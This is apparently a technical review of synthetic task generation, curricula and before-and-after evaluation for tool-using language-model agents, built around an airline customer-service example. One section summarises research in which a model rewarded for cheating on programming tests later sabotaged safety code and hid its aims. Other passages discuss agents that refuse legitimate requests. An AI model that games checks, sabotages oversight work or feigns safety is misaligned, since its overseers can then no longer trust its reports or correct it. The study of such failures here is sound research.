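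The experiment compares training with new tasks to training without them, so even taken at face value, it doesn't test the variance rule. For that, Chen and colleagues would have needed a comparison with the same number of variations generated from randomly chosen tasks.

### TRACE: inferring what the agent lacks

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's successful and failed rollouts, infers which capabilities the agent lacks, and builds a training environment for each. By contrast, a variance score shows that a task is at the right level of difficulty but doesn't identify what the agent finds hard about it.

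A language model first reads the trajectories and writes a list of capabilities, such as checking the policy's conditions before acting. It then labels each capability in each rollout as present, lacking or not needed. TRACE keeps a capability if it passes two thresholds:

- among the rollouts that need it, the share lacking it is at least 20 percentage points higher in failures than in successes
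- at least 10 percent of all failed rollouts lack it.

Suppose the airline agent fails 60 rollouts and passes 40. Checking conditions matters in 30 of the failures, and the agent skips it in 18 of those (60 percent). It matters in 20 of the successes, and the agent skips it in two of those (10 percent). TRACE keeps the capability because the gap is 50 points and the agent skips the check in 30 percent of all failures (18 of 60). Comparing failures with successes removes habits that are equally common in both. It still shows only an association between skipping the check and failing, as with the failure explanations that ProbeAgent tests on sibling tasks.

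In the April 2026 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis ten times on τ²-Bench. Every run found weaknesses in reading structured records, finishing requests with several parts, and checking conditions. Eight runs also found a weakness in passing the right arguments to tools. In their example of an unchecked condition, a customer wants to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket booked 14 days ago, and the agent calls the cancellation tool without checking any of the rules.

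For each weakness, another model writes a program that generates tasks with the same tools but new customers and records. The model is told to aim for tasks that the untrained agent passes 30 to 60 percent of the time, and advised to use partial rewards. In one environment, the agent gets 1 for changing the database correctly and giving the customer the right information, 0.3 if only the database is right, and 0 otherwise. Partial rewards let GRPO learn from a group in which no rollout succeeds completely. The model must also run trial groups of rollouts and aim for rewards to differ within more than 60 percent of the groups.

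For each weakness, Kang and colleagues then train a separate adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. In the April version, the original model reads each request and chooses one adapter or none. The table gives that version's success rates, in percent, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 114 tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
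| No training | 24.0 | 36.8 | 32.9 |
| GRPO on the benchmark itself | 32.0 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| Agent World Model's general environments | 32.0 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Optimised prompt listing the weaknesses | 38.0 | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| Targeted environments, one shared adapter | 38.0 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Targeted environments, one adapter per weakness | 44.0 | 48.2 | 47.0 |

The full system solved 77 of the 164 tasks, compared with 62 after GRPO directly on the benchmark. A single adapter trained on all the targeted environments solved only 67, so most of TRACE's advantage over direct training depends on keeping the adapters separate. Describing the weaknesses to the agent in its prompt, without any training, raised its airline score by 14 points, compared with 20 for the full system.

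The later version uses a trained combination of adapters instead of choosing a single one. Kang and colleagues report an overall score of 48.2 percent on τ²-Bench and an increase from 26 to 41 percent on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The April version doesn't report using separate τ²-Bench tasks for diagnosis and scoring. The new environments have their own customers and records, so the agent didn't practise the test tasks directly. But the developers chose what to teach based on failures on the benchmark, so the scores may overstate how much the agent would improve on new requests.

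### Envs-FORGE: moving each task towards a 50 percent pass rate

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of existing tasks for agents that use the command line. It estimates how often the current agent passes each task, then chooses whether to make the task harder, make it easier or vary it at the same level. Each change can deepen the same skill or move to a neighbouring one, which gives six options.

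Every option has an assumed effect on the pass rate. Making a task harder lowers the rate by 25 points if the skill stays the same and by about 16 points if it changes. Making it easier has the opposite effect. If the predicted rate is *p̃*, the option's score is

*F* = exp(−(*p̃* − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.2²))

which is highest at 50 percent. For a seed that the agent passes 90 percent of the time, making it harder within the same skill gives a predicted rate of 65 percent and a score of 0.75. Varying it at the same level leaves the rate at 90 percent and scores only 0.14. The system uses an optimisation program to choose, but with each seed decided separately this is close to picking the highest of six numbers.

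Envs-FORGE differs most from DreamGym in how it handles tasks that the agent never passes. DreamGym's rule scores these tasks 0 and skips them, while Envs-FORGE makes them easier. If the agent passes a task once in eight attempts, DreamGym may use it to write a harder version, which the agent will probably always fail, while Envs-FORGE turns it into a simpler one.

A language model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software environment together. The system accepts the result only if the reference solution passes the new tests. These checks don't measure the agent's pass rate again, so the 25-point shift remains an assumption. A task meant to have a 50 percent pass rate could turn out to be trivial or impossible for the agent.

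Wu and colleagues compared Envs-FORGE with three fixed recipes that also supplied 100 verified environments each. Few-shot prompting produces a close variant of the seed, Self-Instruct generates a related task, and Evol-Instruct makes tasks deeper or broader. The table gives success rates in percent for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The first two columns show results on sets of command-line tasks.

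| Training tasks | tb-core | tb-2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 23.0 | 73.4 |
| Few-shot | 43.2 | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 45.6 | 27.3 | 75.2 |
| Evol-Instruct | 46.8 | 25.6 | 75.8 |
| Envs-FORGE | 49.2 | 29.4 | 77.1 |

Envs-FORGE came first on all three benchmarks, but the best fixed recipe on each achieved 65 to 74 percent of its gain. Few-shot prompting supplied just as many verified new tasks and achieved only 17 to 35 percent of the gain, so such tasks are not enough by themselves. Wu and colleagues give no error estimates for the margins of 1.3 to 2.4 points over the best recipe, and they didn't run their system with the selector switched off. The extra points could therefore come from the choice of difficulty, the availability of easier tasks or some other difference in how the system writes tasks.

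### General Agent: measuring each new task before accepting it

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) measures the pass rate instead of assuming it. One agent, the synthesizer, invents a setting such as a day spa and writes a simple task with a database, tools, a checker and a reference solution. The checker must reject the starting database and accept the one the reference solution produces. Another agent, the solver, then attempts the task 20 times. If its pass rate is outside the target range, the synthesizer revises the task and tries again.

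The synthesizer then makes the task harder in four stages. It can add conditions, enlarge the database, supply irrelevant tools or put spelling mistakes in the customer's message. Prime Intellect used the open model GLM-5.1 as the synthesizer and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the solver, and generated 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings. The table gives average pass rates in percent.

| Level | Target | GPT-5-mini | GLM-5.1 | Steps in reference solution |
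|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 60–80 | 75.7 | 92.8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 40–60 | 60.1 | 89.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 20–40 | 40.7 | 86.3 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 0–20 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 20.5 |

Prime Intellect states that GPT-5-mini's pass rates fall within the target ranges, but the model's averages at the three hardest levels are slightly above them. Measurements from 20 rollouts are also imprecise. A task with a true pass rate of 30 percent has only about a 78 percent chance of scoring between 20 and 40 percent.

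A task's difficulty for one model is a poor guide to its difficulty for another. GLM-5.1's median pass rate is 98 percent at the collection's hardest level, and Prime Intellect concedes that the model has little left to learn from these tasks. A developer should therefore measure pass rates with the agent being trained, or at least with one of similar ability.

Like the variance score, the measured rate doesn't show why attempts fail. The customer quoted in one spa task has a budget of $200, but Prime Intellect's description gives the limit as $195. If the checker enforces the lower figure, it will reject a correct $198 booking. The reference solution could still pass, and the task would just look a little harder than it is.

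Prime Intellect trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on all but the easiest tasks. Over 200 steps, the model's average reward on these training tasks rose from 30 percent to about 70 percent. The evidence of transfer to other tasks comes from a different experiment, in which a Nemotron model learned to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's conversations. Its score rose from 18.9 to 52.3 percent on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers. The Nemotron model had not yet had the usual training to follow instructions and use tools, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of a tool call. Neither experiment compares the graded tasks with ungraded ones.

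### A curriculum for the airline agent

Suppose tests on sibling tasks have confirmed that the airline agent refunds old, uninsured economy bookings when the customer insists. Before writing any training tasks, the developer should set aside some tasks for testing. The siblings that confirmed the failure should be used for training rather than testing. They were identified because the agent failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck, so the agent's score on them would probably rise even if training achieved nothing.

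The new tasks should vary the customer's reason, the date, the route and the number of times the customer asks. About half should involve an insistent customer whom the policy entitles to a refund, so that the agent can't earn full reward by refusing everyone who insists. The developer then checks each task as described above and runs the current agent on it eight times. The results might look like this:

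| Task | Successes in eight | Score | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund due; customer insists three times | 0 | 0 | Write an easier version |
| No refund due; customer insists once | 3 | 0.234 | Train on it and write variations |
| Refund due; customer insists three times | 8 | 0 | Keep a few |

The last row is an exception to the variance rule. These tasks teach the agent nothing now, but if it starts to refuse legitimate refunds, some rollouts will fail and GRPO will begin to correct it. A selector that discarded every task with a score of 0 would remove this protection. Later, when the agent reliably refuses customers who insist once, the developer can bring back the harder version, but this requires repeating the measurements during training. Envs-FORGE and General Agent generated their collections beforehand, so their tasks couldn't be adjusted to the agent's progress in this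 way.

None of these papers establishes what share of the training tasks should be new. A quarter is a cautious starting point. A batch of 64 tasks would then have 16 about insistent customers, half of them with a refund due, and 48 from the original mix of bookings, changes, baggage and ordinary cancellations. The developer could also train one agent with no new tasks and another with half new tasks, then compare all three. TRACE can train entirely on targeted tasks because each adapter is separate and the original model remains available for other requests. An agent that keeps all its training in one set of weights has no original model to fall back on, so its training needs to include the original tasks.

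Comparing the shares requires a separate set of tasks, because picking the best of three agents on the final test would inflate the winner's score. The final test should contain original airline tasks that were not used for diagnosis, generation or choosing the share, along with new tasks involving insistent customers. All variations of one seed should go on the same side of the split between training and test, because testing on a customer who differs from a training customer only in name and flight number mostly measures memory. It also helps to reserve a whole kind of request for the test. If every insistent customer in training wants a refund, the test can include some who insist on free baggage, which would show whether the agent has learned to apply the policy under pressure or only to refuse refunds.

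## Checking whether training broadened or narrowed the agent

Suppose the airline agent has finished its curriculum and no longer gives in to insistent customers who aren't entitled to a refund. It may have learned to apply the policy, or only to refuse anyone who asks twice. Its score on these customers would rise either way. It may also have become worse at something nobody tested.

### Four kinds of test

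To tell these outcomes apart, a developer needs tests that differ from the training tasks by different amounts.

| Test | Example for the airline agent | What an improvement shows |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same environment | Different passengers and bookings under the same policy | The agent didn't just memorise its training tasks |
| New environments from the same generator | A hotel booking system written by the same pipeline | The skill carries over to other systems that this generator produces |
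| Independently built benchmarks | A telephone company's support desk, designed by other people | The skill doesn't depend on the generator's conventions |
| Real use | Live customers, split at random between the old and new agents | The new agent serves this airline's customers better |

Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-1.5 on new tasks in the six artificial websites it had trained on. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 71.8 percent of them. Its predecessor, which had trained only on the open web, solved 18.8 percent, and the GPT-5.4 agent that produced the demonstrations solved 79.4 percent. The researchers had removed tasks that overlapped with the training set, so the model wasn't repeating memorised answers. But it had trained on the same pages and buttons, so the result doesn't show how it would do on a site it hadn't trained on.

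New environments from the same generator are a harder test, but they still follow its conventions. In Agent World Model, for example, the user is always logged in at the start, the agent must begin by listing the tools, and no task requires it to refuse. An agent could learn these regularities and do well in every environment the system generates, but fail in environments where they don't hold.

A benchmark made by other people avoids this problem only if it had no influence on the training data. The Fara-1.5 models refused all 111 harmful tasks in the WebTailBench-Refusals benchmark, but their training data included variations of that benchmark's tasks written by a language model. The perfect score is therefore closer to a result on new tasks in the same environment than to a result on an independent benchmark.

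The airline cares most about how the agent performs in real use, but comparing last month's agent with this month's can mislead because the customers and their problems also change. Randomly assigning conversations to the two agents avoids this problem. Awadallah and colleagues report that people in internal studies found the new model smoother to work with, but give no figures.

### Evidence that varied environments help

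Wang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 environments from Agent World Model and tested each version on three outside benchmarks. Training on 10 environments made the model much worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further.

This is good evidence that training on a small set of environments can do harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of having few environments from the effect of having few tasks. Each environment has at most ten tasks, so 10 environments have at most 100. In a full training run of 96 steps with 64 tasks each, the agent would attempt each of those tasks at least 61 times, with 16 rollouts each time. With 526 environments and 3,315 tasks, it would attempt each task about twice. The damage could therefore come from repeating the same few tasks. Comparing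 10 environments with 330 tasks each against 526 environments with about six each would separate the two effects.

The improvement was also uneven. After training on all 526 environments, the 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly 10 points on BFCLv3 but solved only one more task on MCP-Universe. Wang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's BFCLv3 success rate rose from 53.6 to 80.3 percent on the tasks with the fewest tool calls, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 percent on those with the most. The model learned to use a wider range of tools without getting much better at long tasks.

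Awadallah and colleagues state that "environment diversity matters more than data volume". They cite two other papers for this, and their own experiments don't test it. The claim agrees with the results of DIVE, where adding domains helped more than adding examples.

One Fara-1.5 experiment tests whether learning carries over from artificial websites to real ones. The researchers built copies of four live sites, including a recipe site and GitHub, and trained a model on tasks in the copies. It then solved 83.4 percent of a benchmark's tasks on the live sites, compared with 73.4 percent for a control model trained on a small amount of data from other sites. It beat the control on all four sites, by 5 to 14 points. The copies were evidently close enough to be useful, even without the adverts and delays of the originals. But this isn't evidence of general skill, because the model had practised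 on copies of the sites used in the test and had more training data than the control.

### Where the improvement stopped

Chen and colleagues tested how far an agent's skills carried over after training in DreamGym. An agent trained on WebShop's online shop did better on WebArena's websites than models trained to imitate recorded trajectories from WebArena. The same was true in the other direction. The imitation-trained models were weak, though, solving only 5.5 to 7.3 percent of WebArena's tasks and 32 to 35 percent of WebShop's.

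Agents trained on either web benchmark did significantly worse on ALFWorld's household tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two domains are too different for the agent's learned representation to cover both. Web training may have damaged the agent's household skills or only failed to improve them. To find out which, a developer has to compare the trained agent with the same model before training.

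Ping and colleagues made this kind of comparison for general-purpose agents. They tested four published 8-billion-parameter agents, each trained on a broad range of synthetic tasks, alongside Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without that training. They used τ²-Bench and CAR-Bench, the in-car assistant test. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telephone | Car, ordinary | Car, ambiguous | Car, hallucination | Average |
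|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 40 | 39 |
| EnvScaler | 36 | 57 | 33 | 48 | 34 | 34 | 40 |
| Klear-AgentForge | 39 | 70 | 26 | 46 | 29 | 36 | 41 |
| AgentSkiller | 34 | 64 | 65 | 49 | 34 | 33 | 47 |
| AgenticQwen | 44 | 64 | 45 | 55 | 32 | 56 | 49 |

The averages rose by 1 to 10 points, but scores on some types of task changed much more. All four agents beat Qwen3-8B by 16 to 29 points in retail, and they also did better on ordinary car requests. None was clearly better on ambiguous requests, and three were worse on the hallucination tasks, which check whether the assistant recognises its limits. Those three drops are only 4 to 7 points, and repeated runs can differ by several points, so any one of them could be noise. Still, broad training data clearly didn't produce an equally broad improvement.

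The way researchers run a test can also change the apparent effect of training. In Ping and colleagues' test, EnvScaler scored 7 points lower than its base model, Qwen3-8B, on telephone tasks. In Wang and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter EnvScaler agent scored 14 points higher than its base model in the same domain. Wang and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark and made agents reach every tool through two general commands. The base model scored 18 percent in their test, compared with 40 percent in Ping and colleagues' test. A developer should therefore run the old and new agents through the same harness and never take the "before" score from somebody else's paper.

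EnvScaler's results on BFCLv3 show another kind of narrowing. The trained agent scored 36.8 percent overall, down from 53.8 for the base model, because it did much worse on single function calls. But it improved from 76.4 to 90.3 percent in the hallucination category, which tests whether an agent refrains from calling a function when none is suitable. The agent may have become too reluctant to call functions, although trouble with the benchmark's format could produce similar scores.

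By contrast, Agent World Model's 8-billion-parameter agent improved at ordinary function calls but fell from 76.4 to 70.8 percent in the hallucination category. Wang and colleagues think the reward probably caused this drop. Their format rules require a successful tool call after the agent has listed the tools, so an agent that correctly declined at once would get −1. The smaller and larger models' scores in this category hardly changed.

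### How a training loop narrows an agent

Training is more likely to narrow the agent when it runs as a loop, in which a generator writes tasks, a filter removes some, the agent trains on the rest, and the results determine what the generator writes next.

A generator is most likely to write tasks that resemble what it has seen most often. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes a bias towards clean, familiar tasks and against rare, demanding ones. For an airline, the generator might write hundreds of simple cancellations and hardly any tasks about a family booking where one passenger has already flown.

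Filters can then amplify the bias. The filter in the earlier example reduced the share of hard tasks from 50 to 27 percent. If the next round of tasks has the same mix as the tasks that passed and goes through the same filter, the share falls to 12 percent, and a round later to 5 percent. GRPO has a similar effect even without a filter. Each of the three Agent World Model agents failed every attempt at 24 to 28 percent of its training tasks, so its rewards for completing tasks came entirely from the others.

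Training also makes the rewarded strategy more probable, sometimes at the expense of alternatives. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt. With eight attempts per task, it has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent, chance of solving a given task at least once. After training, it always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. A developer who looks only at the average success rate would see it rise from 30 to 50 percent and miss that, with eight attempts per task, the agent now solves only half of the tasks instead of nearly all.

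Finally, new tasks are often based on old ones. DreamGym writes variations on tasks that the agent sometimes passes, so situations missing from the original tasks may never appear. Each round can then look well matched to the agent's ability even if the whole curriculum covers only a narrow range of situations.

### What controlled studies found

The clearest experiments on this problem use mathematics, where one copy of a language model writes problems and another copy solves them. In the R-Zero method, the writer earns a reward when the solver's answers disagree. If *a* is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

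*r* = min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also set the reward to 0 when *a* is below 0.3 or above 0.7. With ten answers, a problem on which six agree would earn 0.4, and one on which nine agree would earn nothing. Nobody checks that the problem has a correct answer, so a confusing question can earn as much as a difficult one.

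Dineen and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds. Nearly all the loss in variety happened between the first and second rounds, after which their measures levelled off. Standard measures of repeated wording did not detect this loss. Dineen and colleagues argue that the writer had settled on a few templates that reliably caused disagreement and varied only their surface details.

Their remedy randomly blocks some of the writer's tokens (words and parts of words) in each batch, so the writer can't keep using the same phrases. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

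| Model size | Untrained | Ordinary loop | 15% of tokens blocked | 25% of tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8 billion | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The ordinary loop barely improved the larger model, while blocking 25 percent of tokens added 4.4 points. If the published errors for each benchmark are independent, that gain is about 2.6 standard errors. It is probably real, though it is also the best of several settings. The same setting hurt the smaller model. Raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make the writer more random, didn't work because at 1.5 or above the writer couldn't produce enough valid problems to fill a batch.

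*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) found a similar pattern and identified two gaps in R-Zero's penalty for repetition. The penalty compares problems only within a batch, so the writer can repeat problems from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels even if both need the same calculation. During training, the penalty fell while actual repetition rose, both within rounds and between them.

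R-Diverse therefore keeps a record of all earlier problems. A language model turns each new problem into a short program that solves it, and the system compares these programs instead of the problems' wording. R-Diverse also takes 30 percent of the solver's training problems from earlier rounds so the solver doesn't forget them. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 percent before training to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero's score reached 49.1 after three rounds, then typically levelled off or declined.

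Training on mathematics also helped with other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many fields, the same model improved from 37.4 to 55.2 percent with R-Diverse and to 51.5 percent with R-Zero. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers properly. Even so, the solver's scores can rise on tests outside the curriculum's subject while the curriculum loses variety.

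These studies show that variety can be lost quickly, that common measures can miss the loss, and that developers can reduce it. They don't show how quickly it would happen in an airline simulation, where a database can show whether a task was done and a writer can't earn a reward just by causing disagreement. But the airline's policy has far fewer rules than mathematics has kinds of problem, so a generator may start to repeat itself sooner.

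A single pass through a generator can produce many environments without losing variety. Wang and colleagues found that the average difference between Agent World Model's environments stayed stable as the collection grew to 1,000, while the number of topics kept rising. They had removed near-duplicates and limited the share of common categories. Results were similar with three different language models as the generator, which suggests that the pipeline's design matters more than the choice of model. But the environments didn't depend on how earlier agents had performed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether variety would last in a loop where they do.

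### Model collapse is a different process

The term "model collapse", which developers sometimes use for any such loss, comes from research on imitation. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on text, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly distorted text. Keeping 10 percent of the original data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

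Chance alone can start this process. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 sentences, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, so no later model can learn it.

Using text from more than one model can help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of generated text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their combined output for ten rounds. A single model did best for the first two or three rounds, but then quickly got worse at predicting text. The group of 16 started badly because each model had little data, but it improved over time.

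A reinforcement-learning loop for agents loses variety mainly by selection rather than by chance, because the checker rewards only some actions and the developer picks tasks according to the results. A programmed environment also keeps enforcing the same rules however narrow the agent becomes, whereas a text model trained on its own output has no outside source of correction. Some agent systems, such as DreamGym, fall between these two cases. DreamGym's experience model draws on a store of past rollouts that increasingly consists of its own predictions. Chen and colleagues warn that without new tasks this store may fill with repetitive examples.

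Keeping some original data is a sensible precaution in both cases. For the airline, that means including original tasks in every round, along with any real conversations it is allowed to use.

### When a rewarded shortcut spreads

Training can also broaden an agent's behaviour in harmful ways. If a faulty checker rewards a shortcut, the agent may learn harmful behaviour beyond that shortcut. Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

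The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through additional training documents or in its prompt. One trick makes a program exit with a success signal before the tests run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

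When the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour that it hadn't been trained in. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, including a tool to detect reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs, and its detectors were on average only 65 percent as effective as those of a model that hadn't learned to cheat. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear safe while hiding other aims in about half of its responses.

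After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled those prompts but still misbehaved in agent tasks. An airline that checked its agent only with questions such as "Would you ever mislead a customer?" could miss the same pattern.

Three measures worked. The first was to stop the model from learning to cheat, for example by penalising the shortcuts. The second was to make the situations in safety training more varied. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that taking the shortcut was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This suggests that the model had linked cheating with being a badly behaved system in general, and that permission weakened the link. An airline would still have to repair the checker, because the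 agent would still be cheating instead of doing its job.

The study shows that a shortcut can have wide effects, but not how often this happens. The researchers taught the model the tricks beforehand and chose tasks where those tricks would work. The tricks were also blatant, and a model might not treat exploiting a subtler fault, such as a checker that rewards the word "ineligible", as cheating. A faulty task therefore won't necessarily produce a deceptive agent. But if a developer finds that training rewarded a shortcut, they need to repair the checker and also test the agent for dishonesty and sabotage in unrelated tasks.

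### A before-and-after protocol

Before training, the developer should save the original agent and choose tests, a harness, simulated customers and a number of runs that will stay the same before and after training. It also helps to train a control agent for the same number of steps on only the original tasks. If both agents lose the same skill, the new synthetic tasks probably didn't cause it.

| What to measure | Test for the airline agent | Warning sign |
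|---|---|---|
| Independent benchmarks | Customer-service tasks from a source that played no part in training | Scores rise on generated tasks but stay flat or fall here |
| Untouched skills | Bookings, baggage, plain questions and unfamiliar tools | Any skill is clearly worse than before |
| Variety of strategies | Requests with several acceptable solutions | The agent offers the same solution to everybody |
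| Success over many attempts | Eight or more runs of each task | The average rises, but the agent solves fewer tasks at least once |
| Refusing and stopping | Matched cases in which it should and shouldn't act | One kind of error falls while the other rises |

The developer should report each row separately because an average could hide a loss, as it did for three of the generalist agents.

For success over many attempts, the usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimate is

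pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass@*k* differs from pass^*k*, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed. With two successes in eight runs, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79 percent, while pass^4 is 0. An airline cares more about pass^*k*, because each customer needs the right result the first time. A falling pass@*k* is still a useful warning that the agent has lost solutions it used to find.

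Agent World Model's results suggest that training did not narrow its agents. Its 8-billion-parameter agent improved on τ²-Bench from 26.4 to 33.5 percent with one attempt and from 50.7 to 55.4 percent with four. The 4- and 14-billion-parameter agents also improved on both measures. However, a loss of rare solutions might appear only with many more than four attempts.

The developer can measure the variety of strategies by counting the different sequences of tool calls in successful runs. The comparison should use the same number of successes for each agent, because an agent that succeeds more often has more chances to produce a new sequence. Differences in wording don't count, for the same reason that chickens and rabbits didn't count in R-Diverse. Less variety isn't always a fault, since an ordinary permitted cancellation needs the same few calls every time. The test should therefore use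 cases with real alternatives, such as a customer who can't have a refund but might accept a later flight.

Tests of refusing and stopping need to pair cases where the agent should act with cases where it shouldn't. The training data for Fara-1.5 distinguishes eight situations by whether the user has permitted an irreversible action, fully specified the task, and supplied the necessary personal details. The airline could adapt this by giving the agent two versions of a request for a permitted cancellation, one where the customer has confirmed it and one where the customer has only asked about it. An agent that always stops would pass the second version but fail the first.

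The same applies to insistent customers. Suppose that after training, the agent refuses 90 percent of unjustified refund requests, up from 40 percent, but grants only 70 percent of justified ones, down from 95 percent. It has learned partly to apply the rule and partly just to refuse. The developer should then add more insistent customers who are entitled to a refund and retrain from the saved version.

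Small losses are easy to miss. If an agent succeeds about 40 percent of the time and runs each task once, the developer needs about 770 independent tasks for each version before a 5-point drop is twice its standard error. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. A set of 50 airline tasks can reveal a large drop but not a small one, so the developer should also read runs from some of the tasks where the old agent succeeded and the new one failed.

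When training runs in a loop, the developer should run at least a short version of these tests after every round, not only at the end, because Dineen and colleagues saw most of the loss within a single round. The developer should also keep each version of the agent. If scores on the generator's own tasks keep rising while scores on the independent benchmarks fall, the developer can return to the last version that did well on both and change the tasks before continuing.

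## What a score on synthetic tasks can and cannot show

Suppose the trained airline agent passes 82 percent of a set of synthetic tasks. Someone could cite that score to support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the agent has a weakness in the tasks it failed, that it is better than an agent that passes 75 percent, and that it will give 82 percent of real customers the right result.

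Showing that an agent has a weakness takes the least evidence. If the agent wrongly refunds old, uninsured economy bookings in most runs of several sound tasks, it has that weakness, even if few real customers behave like the simulated ones. This doesn't require a representative sample of tasks or an average score.

To show that one agent is better than another, a developer has to give both the same tasks and the same simulated customers, and run each task several times. The developer should also choose the tasks without regard to either agent's failures, so counts of failure modes from an adaptive search can't rank agents. A test that is too easy can still rank the agents correctly if it inflates both scores by similar amounts.

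The hardest claim to support is that a score on synthetic tasks matches the agent's success rate in real use. For that to be true, the tasks must have the same mix of situations as the airline's real work. In each situation, the agent must succeed as often with simulated customers as with real ones, and it mustn't behave differently because it recognises a test. Synthetic tasks alone can't show that any of these conditions is met.

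### One set of results, two averages

The table shows invented results for two agents in four situations, with each situation's share of the airline's real conversations.

| Situation | Agent A, percent | Agent B, percent | Share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a booking | 95 | 90 | 70% |
| Permitted cancellations | 90 | 88 | 20% |
| Refusals to insistent customers | 60 | 85 | 8% |
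| Family bookings already partly flown | 30 | 80 | 2% |
| Average with equal weights | 69 | 86 | |
| Average with real shares | 90 | 89 | |

For agent A, equal weights give (95 + 90 + 60 + 30) / 4 = 69 percent. The real shares give 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 30 = 90 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is the agent's average success rate across the listed situations, while the second estimates how often it would succeed with this airline's customers.

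The choice of weights also changes which agent looks better. Agent B leads by 17 points with equal weights and trails by 1 with the real shares. An airline that wants the most successful conversations would narrowly prefer agent A. But if a mistake with a family booking costs far more than a wrong answer to a simple question, agent B is probably the better choice. The airline can account for these costs by weighting each situation by its share times the cost of a failure.

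Real shares also change over time. If family bookings rose from 2 to 10 percent of conversations during the school holidays, and simple questions fell from 70 to 62 percent, agent A's expected success rate would drop to 85 percent even though the agent had not changed. A developer who publishes the success rate for each situation lets readers apply their own weights.

The test doesn't need to follow the real shares. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about eight family bookings, too few to measure the rate for that situation. With 100 independent tasks for each situation, the developer can measure all four rates and apply the weights afterwards. For agent A, the standard error of the real-use estimate is then about 1.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the random sample. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises developers to record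 the composition of each simulated set and to keep runs that follow the expected mix separate from targeted probes.

### Hard tasks chosen by one model's failures

Developers often want a test that strong agents don't already pass, so they keep only the tasks that a strong agent often fails. Ping and colleagues used GRADUS to build tests this way. Claude Opus 4.5 developed harder versions of existing benchmark tasks, and the researchers kept the valid ones that it solved in at most five of eight runs.

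Two people then reviewed the reference outcomes, and the final exams contain only the tasks both accepted: 25 for the airline, 26 for retail and 70 (out of 79 candidates) for the in-car assistant. The table compares percentage scores on the original benchmarks and the exams.

| Model and test | Airline | Retail | Car, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original | 88 | 89 | 85 |
| Opus 4.5, exam | 52 | 60 | 43 |
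| GPT-5.2, original | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2, exam | 64 | 62 | 44 |

A drop in Opus's score is partly guaranteed by the selection rule, because some tasks pass the filter through bad luck. Take a task that an agent truly solves 80 percent of the time. The probability that it succeeds in five or fewer of eight runs is

1 − Σ_{i=6}^{8} C(8, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(8−*i*) ≈ 0.20

If a developer started with 100 such tasks, the filter would keep about 20. The agent would have solved those 20 about 58 percent of the time in the runs used for selection, so they would look hard. In new runs, it would solve them 80 percent of the time.

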